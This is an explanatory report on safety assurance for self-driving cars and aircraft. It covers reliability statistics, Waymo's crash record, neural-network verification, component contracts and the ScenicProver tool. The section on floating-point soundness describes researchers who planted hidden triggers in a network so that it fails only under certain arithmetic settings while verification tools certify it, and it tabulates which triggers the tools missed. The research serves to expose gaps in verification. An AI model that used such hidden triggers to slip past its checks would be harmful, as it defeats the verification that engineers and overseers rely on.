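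The calculation also assumes that a faulty program fails independently from one hour to the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if the assessor has some doubt about this assumption, the worst-case confidence in a limit on the failure rate rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A likely reason is that a system whose successes occur in clusters can also produce a very long run of successes, and such a run would give little information about its long-term failure rate.

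### Starting with a small fleet

Even with the factor of ten, a claim about a billion hours would need 100 million hours of testing. Bootstrapping avoids this by starting with a smaller claim. Only a few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, perhaps for 100,000 hours in total. Given the prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support a claim about that year, and ten copies running in parallel can complete them in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support a claim about the next million. Five such steps lead from the original tests to a claim about a billion hours.

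Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, has criticised this approach. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he rejects bootstrapping that starts only from tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. He also objects that the first users take a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethically acceptable because the estimated risk is tolerable from the first day and later experience only lowers the estimate.

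Their reply holds only if the prior confidence is justified. If the assessors were too optimistic about the design, the first passengers bear a risk that nobody calculated. Aviation has a partial remedy, because operators must report failures and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults considerably improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect, though this helps later passengers more than the first ones.

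### Why the argument fails for learned components

The calculation fails at its first step for the camera network in the braking car. Bloomfield and Rushby write that classical assurance needs a nearly complete understanding of how a system works. They consider this infeasible for learned components, because developers arrive at the components' behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples.

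Engineers have usually seen a perception network make mistakes, so they know it has faults. In that case, their confidence that it has none is zero, which is lower than in the last row of the table. Without some other source of prior knowledge, the tests have to support the whole claim.

The calculation also assumes that a faulty program will keep failing at the same rate. A distribution shift breaks this assumption, but it weakens a claim about verified software much less than a claim based on testing alone, because a program without faults remains free of them in any environment with the same range of demands and required responses. How often each input occurs matters only in the 5% case, in which the program has faults. After a shift, the assessor can therefore still claim 95% confidence that the program has no faults, even if the earlier tests no longer provide any evidence. The engineers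 have no such confidence in the camera network, so they have to correct the old test results for the shift or start testing again.

### What driverless mileage can show

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied the argument about test length to self-driving cars. If human drivers cause about 11 deaths per billion miles, then by the rule of three, self-driving cars must drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would take about ten years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers would take the same fleet about 1,000 years.

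Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now covered the first of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
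|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence that the fleet was in fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have been. It doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires a run without deaths by a system that doesn't change. Waymo's figures combine many software releases and include no separate result for deaths, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to give one.

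The record is also far from the aircraft target. At 30 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about nine million hours. With three serious crashes in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the serious crash rate is about one per 1.2 million hours, more than 800 times the target of one per billion hours.

Earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, by Kusano and colleagues. The first found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries over 7.1 million miles. The second covered 56.7 million miles, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles that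 found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than for human-driven vehicles. All these studies depend on the operator's mileage, so outsiders can repeat them only for companies that publish it.

The human figures are uncertain too. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. It also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

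The overall reduction is an average, like the coverage figures discussed earlier. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The overall benefit would therefore be smaller where rear-end crashes make up more of the total.

Operating records can also lack important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can allow a car's planned movement or intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that it failed, an assessor doesn't know how many dangers it missed. The paper shows that even cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. It is also hard to judge whether an intervention was needed, because if the car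 brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

### New software and new cities

Waymo's record covers earlier software on roads where the company already operated. Using it to predict the safety of the next release requires a reason to believe the changes did no harm. Waymo doesn't claim the record provides such a reason. It pools the releases because smaller groups would give less precise results, and it approves each new release through a separate safety review.

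Salako and Muhammad describe recent methods for applying evidence gathered before a software change to the new version. One assumes that the change improved the software, and another uses prior confidence that the software has no faults. For conventional software, engineers can sometimes justify such assumptions by examining the lines they changed. Retraining a neural network can alter millions of its internal numbers at once, so engineers have to rely mostly on new tests.

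A fix for a specific problem may also be incomplete. Waymo updated its whole fleet by November 2025 because some cars had driven past stopped school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the US road safety regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. Driving past a stopped school bus seldom injures anyone, so the fleet's crash rate could stay low even if the problem persisted.

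Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets because the company has few freeway miles. Freeways are a new operating condition, and nobody could have predicted from an injury rate on city streets that the cars would enter closed freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs closing the ramps. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The company said it knew of no collisions or injuries from cars entering closed lanes.

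Insurers setting a price for a city where the self-driving cars have never driven must decide how much the record from other cities should count. Jang applied a standard insurance method to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The method estimates each city's risk as a weighted average of its own record and the pooled record of all the cities. The weight on a city's own record was between 12% and 46%, so more than half of every estimate came from the pooled data.

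Pooling gave much better predictions than treating each city separately. Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic, but calculates that it would take about twelve cities to detect whether this helps. More miles in the same four cities would make the estimate of each city's rate more precise, but would still provide only four examples of how cities differ.

Waymo's own figures give some reason for optimism about places similar to those where it already drives. Its rate of injury crashes ranged only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. But the company chose those areas, and none of them gets much snow. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon begin driving without a human behind the wheel in Denver, where it snows every winter. Its 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about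 how the cars perform in snow.

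## What software verification proves, and what it cannot prove about a trained network

The earlier calculation for aircraft software started from an assessor's confidence that a program has no relevant faults. For conventional software, this confidence comes from a chain of documents and checks that connects the code to the safety requirements. Engineers can prove some useful properties of a trained network, but they can't build the same chain for it.

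### From requirement to code

The requirement is that the braking car must stop before it reaches a standing obstacle. The specification turns this into a rule for the software. When the car is travelling at v metres per second, the software must command full braking if the estimated distance to the obstacle is at most v²/16 + 2 metres. At 20 metres per second, the threshold is 27 metres. The programmers then write code that follows the rule.

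Bloomfield and Rushby give names to the three verification tasks mentioned earlier for aircraft software:

- Intent: show that the specification meets the requirement, under stated assumptions about the environment. For the car, v²/16 is the stopping distance and the other 2 metres cover the permitted error in the estimate.
- Correctness: show that the code does what the specification demands.
- Innocuity: show that any code that doesn't come from the requirements does no unacceptable harm.

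Someone must also judge whether the requirements themselves are right. The requirement above does not cover vehicles that drive towards the car, and perfect code would not correct that omission. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, stating the assumptions about the environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the process.

Engineers use several methods for the three tasks, and each finds different mistakes. Reviewers read and compare the documents and the code. They can notice a missing case, which no test of the existing rules would show, but they also overlook things. In requirements-based testing, engineers derive each test from a requirement and run it on the finished program. These tests can expose faults in the compiler or the hardware, but only for the values they try.

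Structural coverage measures which lines and decisions in the code those tests have run. If some code never ran, then a test or requirement is missing, or the code serves no requirement. Coverage therefore helps most with innocuity and is weak evidence of correctness. Suppose a programmer types 26 instead of 16 in the braking rule, so the threshold at 20 metres per second is 17.4 metres. Tests at 10 and 50 metres both pass, and together they run every line and both outcomes of the decision. An attempt to prove the code correct would fail, because the code does not brake at 20 metres. A proof covers every speed and distance, but it still relies on the specification and on an accurate model of how the computer runs the code.

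### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the requirement is to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres. A complete specification would have to define which images show a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs and children half hidden by parked cars, but excluding people on posters. The National Academies note that it isn't clear how to specify even that an image contains a car.

Even people may disagree about how to classify an object. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby list how the car's sensors classified her in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision: as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown. The classification changed back and forth several times, so the car never determined her path. They blame a particularly poor method of combining the sensor data. Even with a better method, a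 definition of "pedestrian" would have to specify whether a person with a bicycle counts as one object or two.

Developers use examples in place of a written definition of the right answer. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. For inputs outside this set, developers have to assume that similar inputs need similar answers. They can also specify an acceptable error rate. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as relatively straightforward for object detection. But an error rate only limits how often the component may be wrong, without defining the right answer for each image.

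This changes all three verification tasks. For intent, engineers have to ask whether the examples represent everything the requirement covers, and for correctness, whether the network answers correctly on images outside those examples. Innocuity is even harder to verify, because training adjusts all the weights together and no weight can be traced to a requirement. The National Academies describe an image classifier that learned to tell bears from dogs by detecting snow in the background. No requirement called for detecting snow, but a reviewer could not have found that behavior in any line of code.

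Structural coverage also loses its value for a trained network. The program that runs the network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so processing a single photograph can execute nearly every line. Coverage would be the same for a well-trained network as for one with random weights. Engineers can still use conventional methods to verify that the program performs the calculation the weights define.

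Researchers have tried to replace line coverage with measures such as neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units that the tests activate. Bensalem and colleagues object that neurons lack the clear meaning that program variables have. They also report only a weak correlation between these measures and faults, so higher coverage doesn't guarantee that testers will find more faults.

### Proving a property of a small network

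Network verification starts from a property that someone can write down. An input-output property requires that for every input in a stated set, the network's output lies in another stated set. Local robustness is a common example. For a chosen image x* and a tolerance ε, it requires that

class(x) = class(x*) for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the distance between two images. Researchers often define this distance as the largest change in any single pixel, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once.

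A toy network shows how a proof works. It reads the brightness of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and estimates a distance d in metres:

h₁ = ReLU(8x₁ − 8x₂), h₂ = ReLU(8x₂ − 8x₁), d = 30 + h₁ + h₂.

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a photograph taken 30 metres from an obstacle, both pixels have a brightness of 0.5, so the estimate is exactly right. The engineers want to prove that if each pixel's brightness changes by at most 0.1, the estimate never exceeds 32 metres.

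1. Both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so 8x₁ − 8x₂ and 8x₂ − 8x₁ each lie between −1.6 and 1.6.
2. After ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.6.
3. The estimate is therefore at most 30 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 33.2 metres. This bound is true but too loose, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive.
4. Split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero and the estimate is at most 31.6 metres. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is zero and the same limit holds. This completes the proof.

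If the pixels could change by 0.15, the property would be false. The estimate is 32.4 metres when x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.35, and a verification tool would return these values as a counterexample.

Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, a number with 91 digits. Modern tools first calculate bounds for the whole problem and split it only where the bounds are too loose. One bound can often settle many cases at once, but in the worst case there are still too many to check.

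### Aircraft networks and the 2026 competition

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that tell an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's state and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

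Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write safety rules in terms of them. For example, a rule can require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Engineers can express "close" and "ahead" as limits on the inputs, but they can't express "a pedestrian ahead" as limits on pixels. The standard set has ten properties, of which four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, making 186 problems. When researchers first tried them, some took days and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

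Like any proof, this one still holds if some inputs become more or less common, but it assumes that the five numbers are right. It also covers only one advisory. Showing that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart requires a proof about the whole control loop.

The main track of the competition had 3,373 problems. The table shows the four tools with the highest scores.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
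|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems. Its developers and others have worked on its methods for years, whereas two researchers had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck in two months. The last column matters because a verification tool is also software and can contain faults. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false claim of proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that, as a longer-term goal, tools should output their proofs.

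The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but a network's size is a poor guide to how much a successful proof covers. The largest network classifies photographs, and in some of its 18 problems only one pixel may change. The vision transformers, a type of network common in image recognition, had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The object detector worked on images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers had replaced its main part with a much smaller network. The permitted movements of an indoor robot's camera included a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that techniques for guaranteed robustness did not yet scale to the object detector of a self-driving car, and these problems are consistent with that.

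In one set of problems, similar to the braking car, the networks generate a small picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. This lets engineers state the property in metres, but the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce.

### Proofs about sampled images

Local robustness requires a network to give the same answer for similar inputs, but that answer can be wrong. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved robustness.

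Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained to make such proofs easier. One classified 83.5% of 10,000 small test photographs correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The tool reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6% of the images. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

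Each of these proofs holds for every image within the tolerance of one test photograph. The next image from a camera will almost certainly lie outside all of these regions. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and covering all possible images would take more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ regions of this size. Most would contain only noise, but nobody can describe exactly which ones contain realistic pictures.

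Engineers have to treat the test photographs as a sample to draw conclusions about future images. If a network has a certified accuracy of 66.0% on 10,000 independent images, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that it would be right and provably robust on at least 64.8% of future images. Each individual result is a mathematical proof, but the guarantee about future images is statistical and holds only if they come from the same distribution as the test photographs.

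Running the verification tool on each new image during use would not remove this condition. The tool could show that small changes leave the answer the same, but not that the answer is right. It might also need many minutes, while the braking car has about a second. The permitted changes are also narrow. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts them with practical disturbances such as rain, fog and alterations that people make to a scene. Fog can change many pixels by far more than 2/255.

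### The proved model and the running program

Verification tools normally treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the program in the car uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds the result of each operation. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because single precision cannot represent 16,777,217. The result is 1 in double precision, or in single precision if the computer subtracts before it adds.

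In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit such errors to find inputs that a network misclassifies in a region where a tool has declared it robust. According to Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, this attack works only if the tool and the running network use different numerical precision. Their own attacks can also exploit the order of additions, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

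A verification tool is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Szász and colleagues prove that a tool can be sound for a network calculated with real numbers but wrong about the program that runs it. To test this, they took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a few units that calculate a sum like the one above. These units made the network give wrong answers when the result revealed a particular precision or order of additions. Accuracy was 98.11% in environments that did not activate the units and 0.11% in every environment that did. For one network, processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to switch between these accuracies, even on the same type of processor with the same library.

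They then ran eight verification tools in ten configurations on 100 test images. A tool that accounted for every possible way of running the network would have certified none of the images.

| Hidden trigger | Environments that activated it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
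| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

These networks were sabotaged on purpose, so the results don't show that ordinary networks differ this much from their real-number models. The hardest trigger never activated in any of the environments tested. In the toy network, the proved limit is 0.4 metres below the permitted one. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 30 are about 0.000002 apart, so ordinary rounding could not make up that difference. But a developer who buys a network from a supplier can't rule out sabotage with a proof that leaves out how the program runs.

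Rounding also matters in networks that were not designed to exploit it, when an output lies almost exactly on the limit. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recalculated each reported counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, the tool that reported it still received full points, but the result did not count against another tool that claimed a proof. The rule is reasonable for a competition, but it leaves open whether the property holds for the running program.

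Szász and colleagues offer no tool that solves the problem. They expect a solution to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations that the verification tool follows exactly, with the same precision and rounding. A new processor or library could then invalidate the proof, even if the weights and camera images stayed the same. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which makes it possible to bound rounding errors.

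### A two-step proposal

Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that existing work cannot deliver provable guarantees for learned components in safety-critical systems. Proofs cover only small networks or restricted changes to the inputs, and testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Their claim is too broad if it includes networks like ACAS Xu, for which tools can prove useful properties, but it remains convincing for perception. The tools can now handle larger networks than in 2023, but someone must still supply the specification.

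They propose two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system to learn how errors of the learned component affect it. For the braking car, they might find that an estimate 3 metres too long can cause a collision, while mistaking a van for a lorry has no effect. In the second step, they examine the component by itself. The aim is a statement of the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the permitted failure probability and 1 − δ is the confidence level.

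Since they don't expect a network to achieve this alone, they add a monitor. It works as follows:

1. Engineers record the network's internal values for inputs whose right answers they know.
2. They group similar records and draw a box around each group, marking the box as good or bad according to whether the network's answers there were right.
3. During operation, the monitor accepts an answer if the new internal values fall in a good box and rejects it if they fall in a bad one. Values outside all the boxes remain uncertain.

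One calculation bounds the error rate within each box, and another bounds how often future inputs fall outside the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work, so their proposal does not yet provide the intended guarantee.

Each box also needs its own evidence, such as 3,000 error-free cases for an error-rate limit of one in 1,000. If the engineers used the same cases to draw the box, the limit could be too optimistic, so they need new cases or a calculation that accounts for the reuse.

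Both calculations assume that the recorded cases come from the operational distribution. The small copy of the popular van would break this assumption. The network's internal values would fall in a good box, so the monitor would accept an estimate several metres too long.

The right form of guarantee also depends on whether components fail together. Bensalem and colleagues consider an overall error rate for perception sufficient only if perception failures are unrelated to failures in other components. Heavy rain, for example, can blur the camera image and lengthen the braking distance at the same time. When failures are linked like this, the researchers recommend a guarantee tied to the current input, because the overall rate does not measure how often the failures coincide.

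## Combining proofs and probabilities through component contracts

To make a claim about the whole car, engineers have to combine a proof about the braking software with an error rate for the camera network. Contracts give both results a common form. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) traces the idea to assume-guarantee reasoning, a long-established way to verify hardware and software part by part.

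### Contracts for the braking car

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second towards a standing obstacle. Its components could have these contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Daylight | The estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 2 metres |
| Braking software | The estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 2 metres | Full braking begins at least 25 metres from the obstacle |
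| Brakes | A dry road and a command for full braking | The car slows by at least 8 metres per second every second |

In daylight, the camera network guarantees exactly what the software assumes. The software then commands full braking at least 25 metres from the obstacle, which is enough distance for the car to stop on a dry road. The whole car therefore has a contract that assumes daylight, a dry road and a standing obstacle, and guarantees that the car stops in time.

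Contracts also let engineers replace parts. A new contract refines an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. A camera with an error limit of 1.5 metres in daylight and at dusk can replace the one in the table, and the argument for the whole car still holds. A camera with the same limit that also needs dry weather cannot, because its contract assumes more.

Hampus and Nyberg (2024) point out in *Formally verifying decompositions of stochastic specifications* that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires this kind of breakdown to be complete, meaning that if every part meets its requirements, the system must meet its own.

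### Adding probabilities

Tests cannot show that the camera network always keeps its guarantee. Suppose that on a given approach its contract holds with a probability of at least p₁, and the contract for the brakes with a probability of at least p₂. Engineers have proved the software's contract, so it always holds. The calculation for the whole car is short:

1. The camera's contract fails with a probability of at most 1 − p₁, and the brakes' contract with a probability of at most 1 − p₂.
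2. The probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of these two numbers. The sum may be too high, because it counts an approach on which both fail twice.
3. Both contracts therefore hold with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

With 0.999 for the camera and 0.9999 for the brakes, the result is 0.9989, or at most 11 failures in 10,000 approaches.

The rule holds whether or not the failures are independent, because it allows for the worst case, in which the camera and the brakes never fail on the same approach. Assuming independence would raise the result by only one in ten million. Independence matters far more for redundant parts, where safety needs only one of them to work.

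For many components, the rule subtracts every component's failure probability from 1. The table assumes a failure probability of one in 1,000 for each.

| Number of components | Lower bound from the rule | Probability if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| 500 | 50.0% | 60.6% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% |

If a system has 100 such components and a target of one failure per billion hours, each component can fail only about once per 100 billion hours. By the rule of three, testing each component would then take 100 times as long as testing the whole system, which is already impossible. A proved contract uses none of the permitted failure rate, so proofs help by leaving fewer components to share it.

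Confidence also falls when contracts are combined. If two bounds each have 95% confidence and rest on independent evidence, both are correct with 90.25% confidence. If they rest on the same test drives, subtracting 5% for each bound from 100% gives a joint confidence of at least 90%.

### Inputs from neighbouring components

The rule works only if all the probabilities refer to the same distribution of approaches. A supplier who tests a component by itself can easily break this condition.

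Suppose the camera component consists of two networks. A detector draws a box around each obstacle, and a distance network estimates the distance from the image inside the box. The supplier of the distance network tests it with boxes that people drew by hand, and it fails on one in 1,000. In the car, however, 10% of the detector's boxes cut off part of the obstacle, and the distance network fails on one in 50 of those. Its failure rate is then

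0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029,

or nearly three times the tested rate. The roads and the weather match the test perfectly, and the entire distribution shift comes from the detector.

Improving the detector can make this worse. Suppose a new version also finds small, distant obstacles that the old one missed. These make up 20% of the boxes, and the distance network fails on one in 20 of them. The distance network's overall failure rate rises to 0.8 × 0.0029 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about one in 80, even though the network is unchanged and the detector is better at its own task.

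The engineers could add an assumption that each box contains the whole obstacle and is at least a certain size, which the detector would then have to guarantee. But the distance network's failure rate would still depend on which of the permitted boxes the detector produces most often. A proved contract doesn't have this problem because it covers every input that satisfies its assumption.

### When an assumption fails

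In logic, a contract holds whenever its assumption is false, whatever the component does. The probability that a contract holds is therefore

P(assumption fails) + P(assumption and guarantee both hold).

Suppose the camera's contract assumes dry weather, and the network misjudges one dry approach in 100 and every approach in rain. The contract still holds on every approach in rain, because its assumption is false there. It therefore holds on 99.0% of approaches in a region where 2% happen in rain, and on 99.3% in a region where 30% do, even though the share of approaches with an accurate estimate is 97.0% in the first region and 69.3% in the second.

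Engineers therefore need separate evidence of how often the assumption holds. For the rainy region, the subtraction rule gives 0.70 + 0.993 − 1 = 0.693, the correct share. A contract can also hold with high probability merely because its assumption rarely holds. If a contract about night driving holds on 99.9% of all approaches and only 1% are at night, the component could still fail on one night approach in ten.

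Further proofs about the braking software that assume a camera error of at most 2 metres can't raise the bound for the car above the bound for the camera. The engineers can instead prove a second contract, in which the software starts braking at least 22 metres from the obstacle as long as the error is at most 5 metres. The speed at impact is then at most √(20² − 2 × 8 × 22), or about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). This contract would cover many of the approaches that the original counts as total failures, but the engineers would have to test how often the error exceeds 5 metres.

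### ScenicProver

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that carries out this kind of combination. It extends Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, such as a road with traffic and weather. A Scenic program defines how often each starting scene occurs, and a simulator calculates what happens next. The tool accepts three types of evidence:

- Tests. The tool runs a number of simulations fixed in advance and counts those in which the contract holds. From this count it calculates an exact lower limit on the probability that the contract holds, at a chosen confidence level.
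- Proofs. The tool translates the component and its contract into a theorem for Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. If Lean accepts the user's proof, the contract holds with a probability of 1 for every distribution of scenes.
- Assumptions. The user enters a probability and a confidence level, based for example on a manufacturer's specification.

The Lean translation covers only loop-free programs that use arithmetic and a few functions, such as minimum, maximum and rounding. This is enough for a safety check in a controller, but not for a general-purpose program or a large network. Another tool, Pacti, works out many of the combined contracts automatically. If Pacti can't show that they imply the required system contract, the user can prove that step in Lean. The final output is an assurance case that lists the evidence behind each result.

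The tool uses the subtraction rule to combine bounds but multiplies their confidence levels, which requires independent evidence. Vin and colleagues note that a single simulation can test several contracts at once. The results may then be dependent, so the confidence levels should be combined with the subtraction rule too. This makes little difference at high confidence, since two levels of 99.9% give almost exactly 99.8% either way.

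A new detector or controller can invalidate test results for components that stayed the same. This is because Vin and colleagues define a test result as holding for a particular distribution of complete simulated runs, and every component influences those runs. Their argument that engineers need to re-test or re-verify only the components that changed is therefore reliable for proved contracts, but not for tested ones.

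Their main new rule, called weak merge, combines two contracts that cover different conditions. Let q be the probability that the conditions of the first contract hold. If that contract holds with a probability of at least p₁ in its own conditions, and the other with at least p₂ in all remaining ones, the merged contract holds with a probability of at least

q · p₁ + (1 − q) · p₂.

Engineers often don't know q, so the tool uses a version that doesn't need it. It draws random scenes and checks each starting scene against the conditions of a proved contract. If the conditions hold, it counts the scene as a success without simulating it. It simulates only the other scenes, so it can cover a larger sample in the same computing time.

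### An emergency brake and a drone

The first case study is an automatic emergency brake that must keep the car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. The car estimates the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median. The assurance case assumes that the radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three values are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the median is too, however wrong the camera may be. This proof covers about 35% of the scenes. Vin and colleagues also prove that the controller brakes fully when the estimated distance is too short, and assume that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99%.

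The second case study is a drone flying along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, but also move closer when it is far away. It combines satellite positioning with a camera-based method that tracks features on the ground. The assumed specifications limit each sensor's error to 0.3 metres when satellite reception is good and the wind is light. Another assumption limits how far the drone's movement can differ from its commands. The proofs cover the 53% of scenes in which all these conditions hold.

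Vin and colleagues gave each analysis eight hours of simulation. The table leaves out simulations that the tool rejected.

| Analysis | Simulated runs | Successes counted without simulation | Failed runs | Bound for the system | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, tests without weak merge | 3,594 | 0 | 220 | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Brake, with proofs and sensor specifications | 3,643 | 1,876 | 197 | 94.59% | 99.8% |
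| Drone, tests only | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% | 99.9% |
| Drone, with proofs and specifications | 1,738 | 1,980 | 0 | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The drone's limit improves only because the sample is larger. At 99.9% confidence, n runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 6.9/n on the failure rate, so counting 3,718 successes instead of 1,752 halves the limit, from 0.39% to 0.19%. If the proofs covered 90% of scenes instead of 53%, the same number of simulations would support a limit almost five times lower than 0.19%.

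The brake result is harder to interpret because Vin and colleagues describe the weaker result as testing the whole system, but its assurance case tests only whether the distance estimate stays accurate. The bound of 91.55% combines 92.55% for perception with an assumed 99% for the brakes. Many inaccurate estimates may be harmless, so a test that counted only runs in which the car came too close might have given a better bound than either analysis.

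The test counts also give reason to doubt the size of the improvement. Both brake analyses use the same description of the scenes to estimate the share of runs in which perception stays accurate. The estimate is 93.9% without weak merge and 96.4% with it. This gap accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points gained, and the larger sample for only half a point. Each estimate is based on thousands of runs, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Either the simulated sensors sometimes broke their assumed limits, which would undermine the higher bound, or the two analyses differed in some other way.

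Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the brake by hand, which took significant time, while the AI coding assistant Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it. ScenicProver generates the theorem directly from the contract, but a mistake in the contract would still go unnoticed.

### What the bounds cover

All four bounds hold for a simulator and a fixed distribution of scenes. For the drone, the weak merge gives some protection if the mix of conditions changes. The proof covers scenes within the sensors' specified conditions, and the limit on the failure rate outside them is 0.40%. If scenes outside those conditions became more common, the overall limit could rise to at most 0.40%, as long as the scenes were otherwise like the simulated ones. A new kind of wind or a different type of wall could still invalidate the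 test results.

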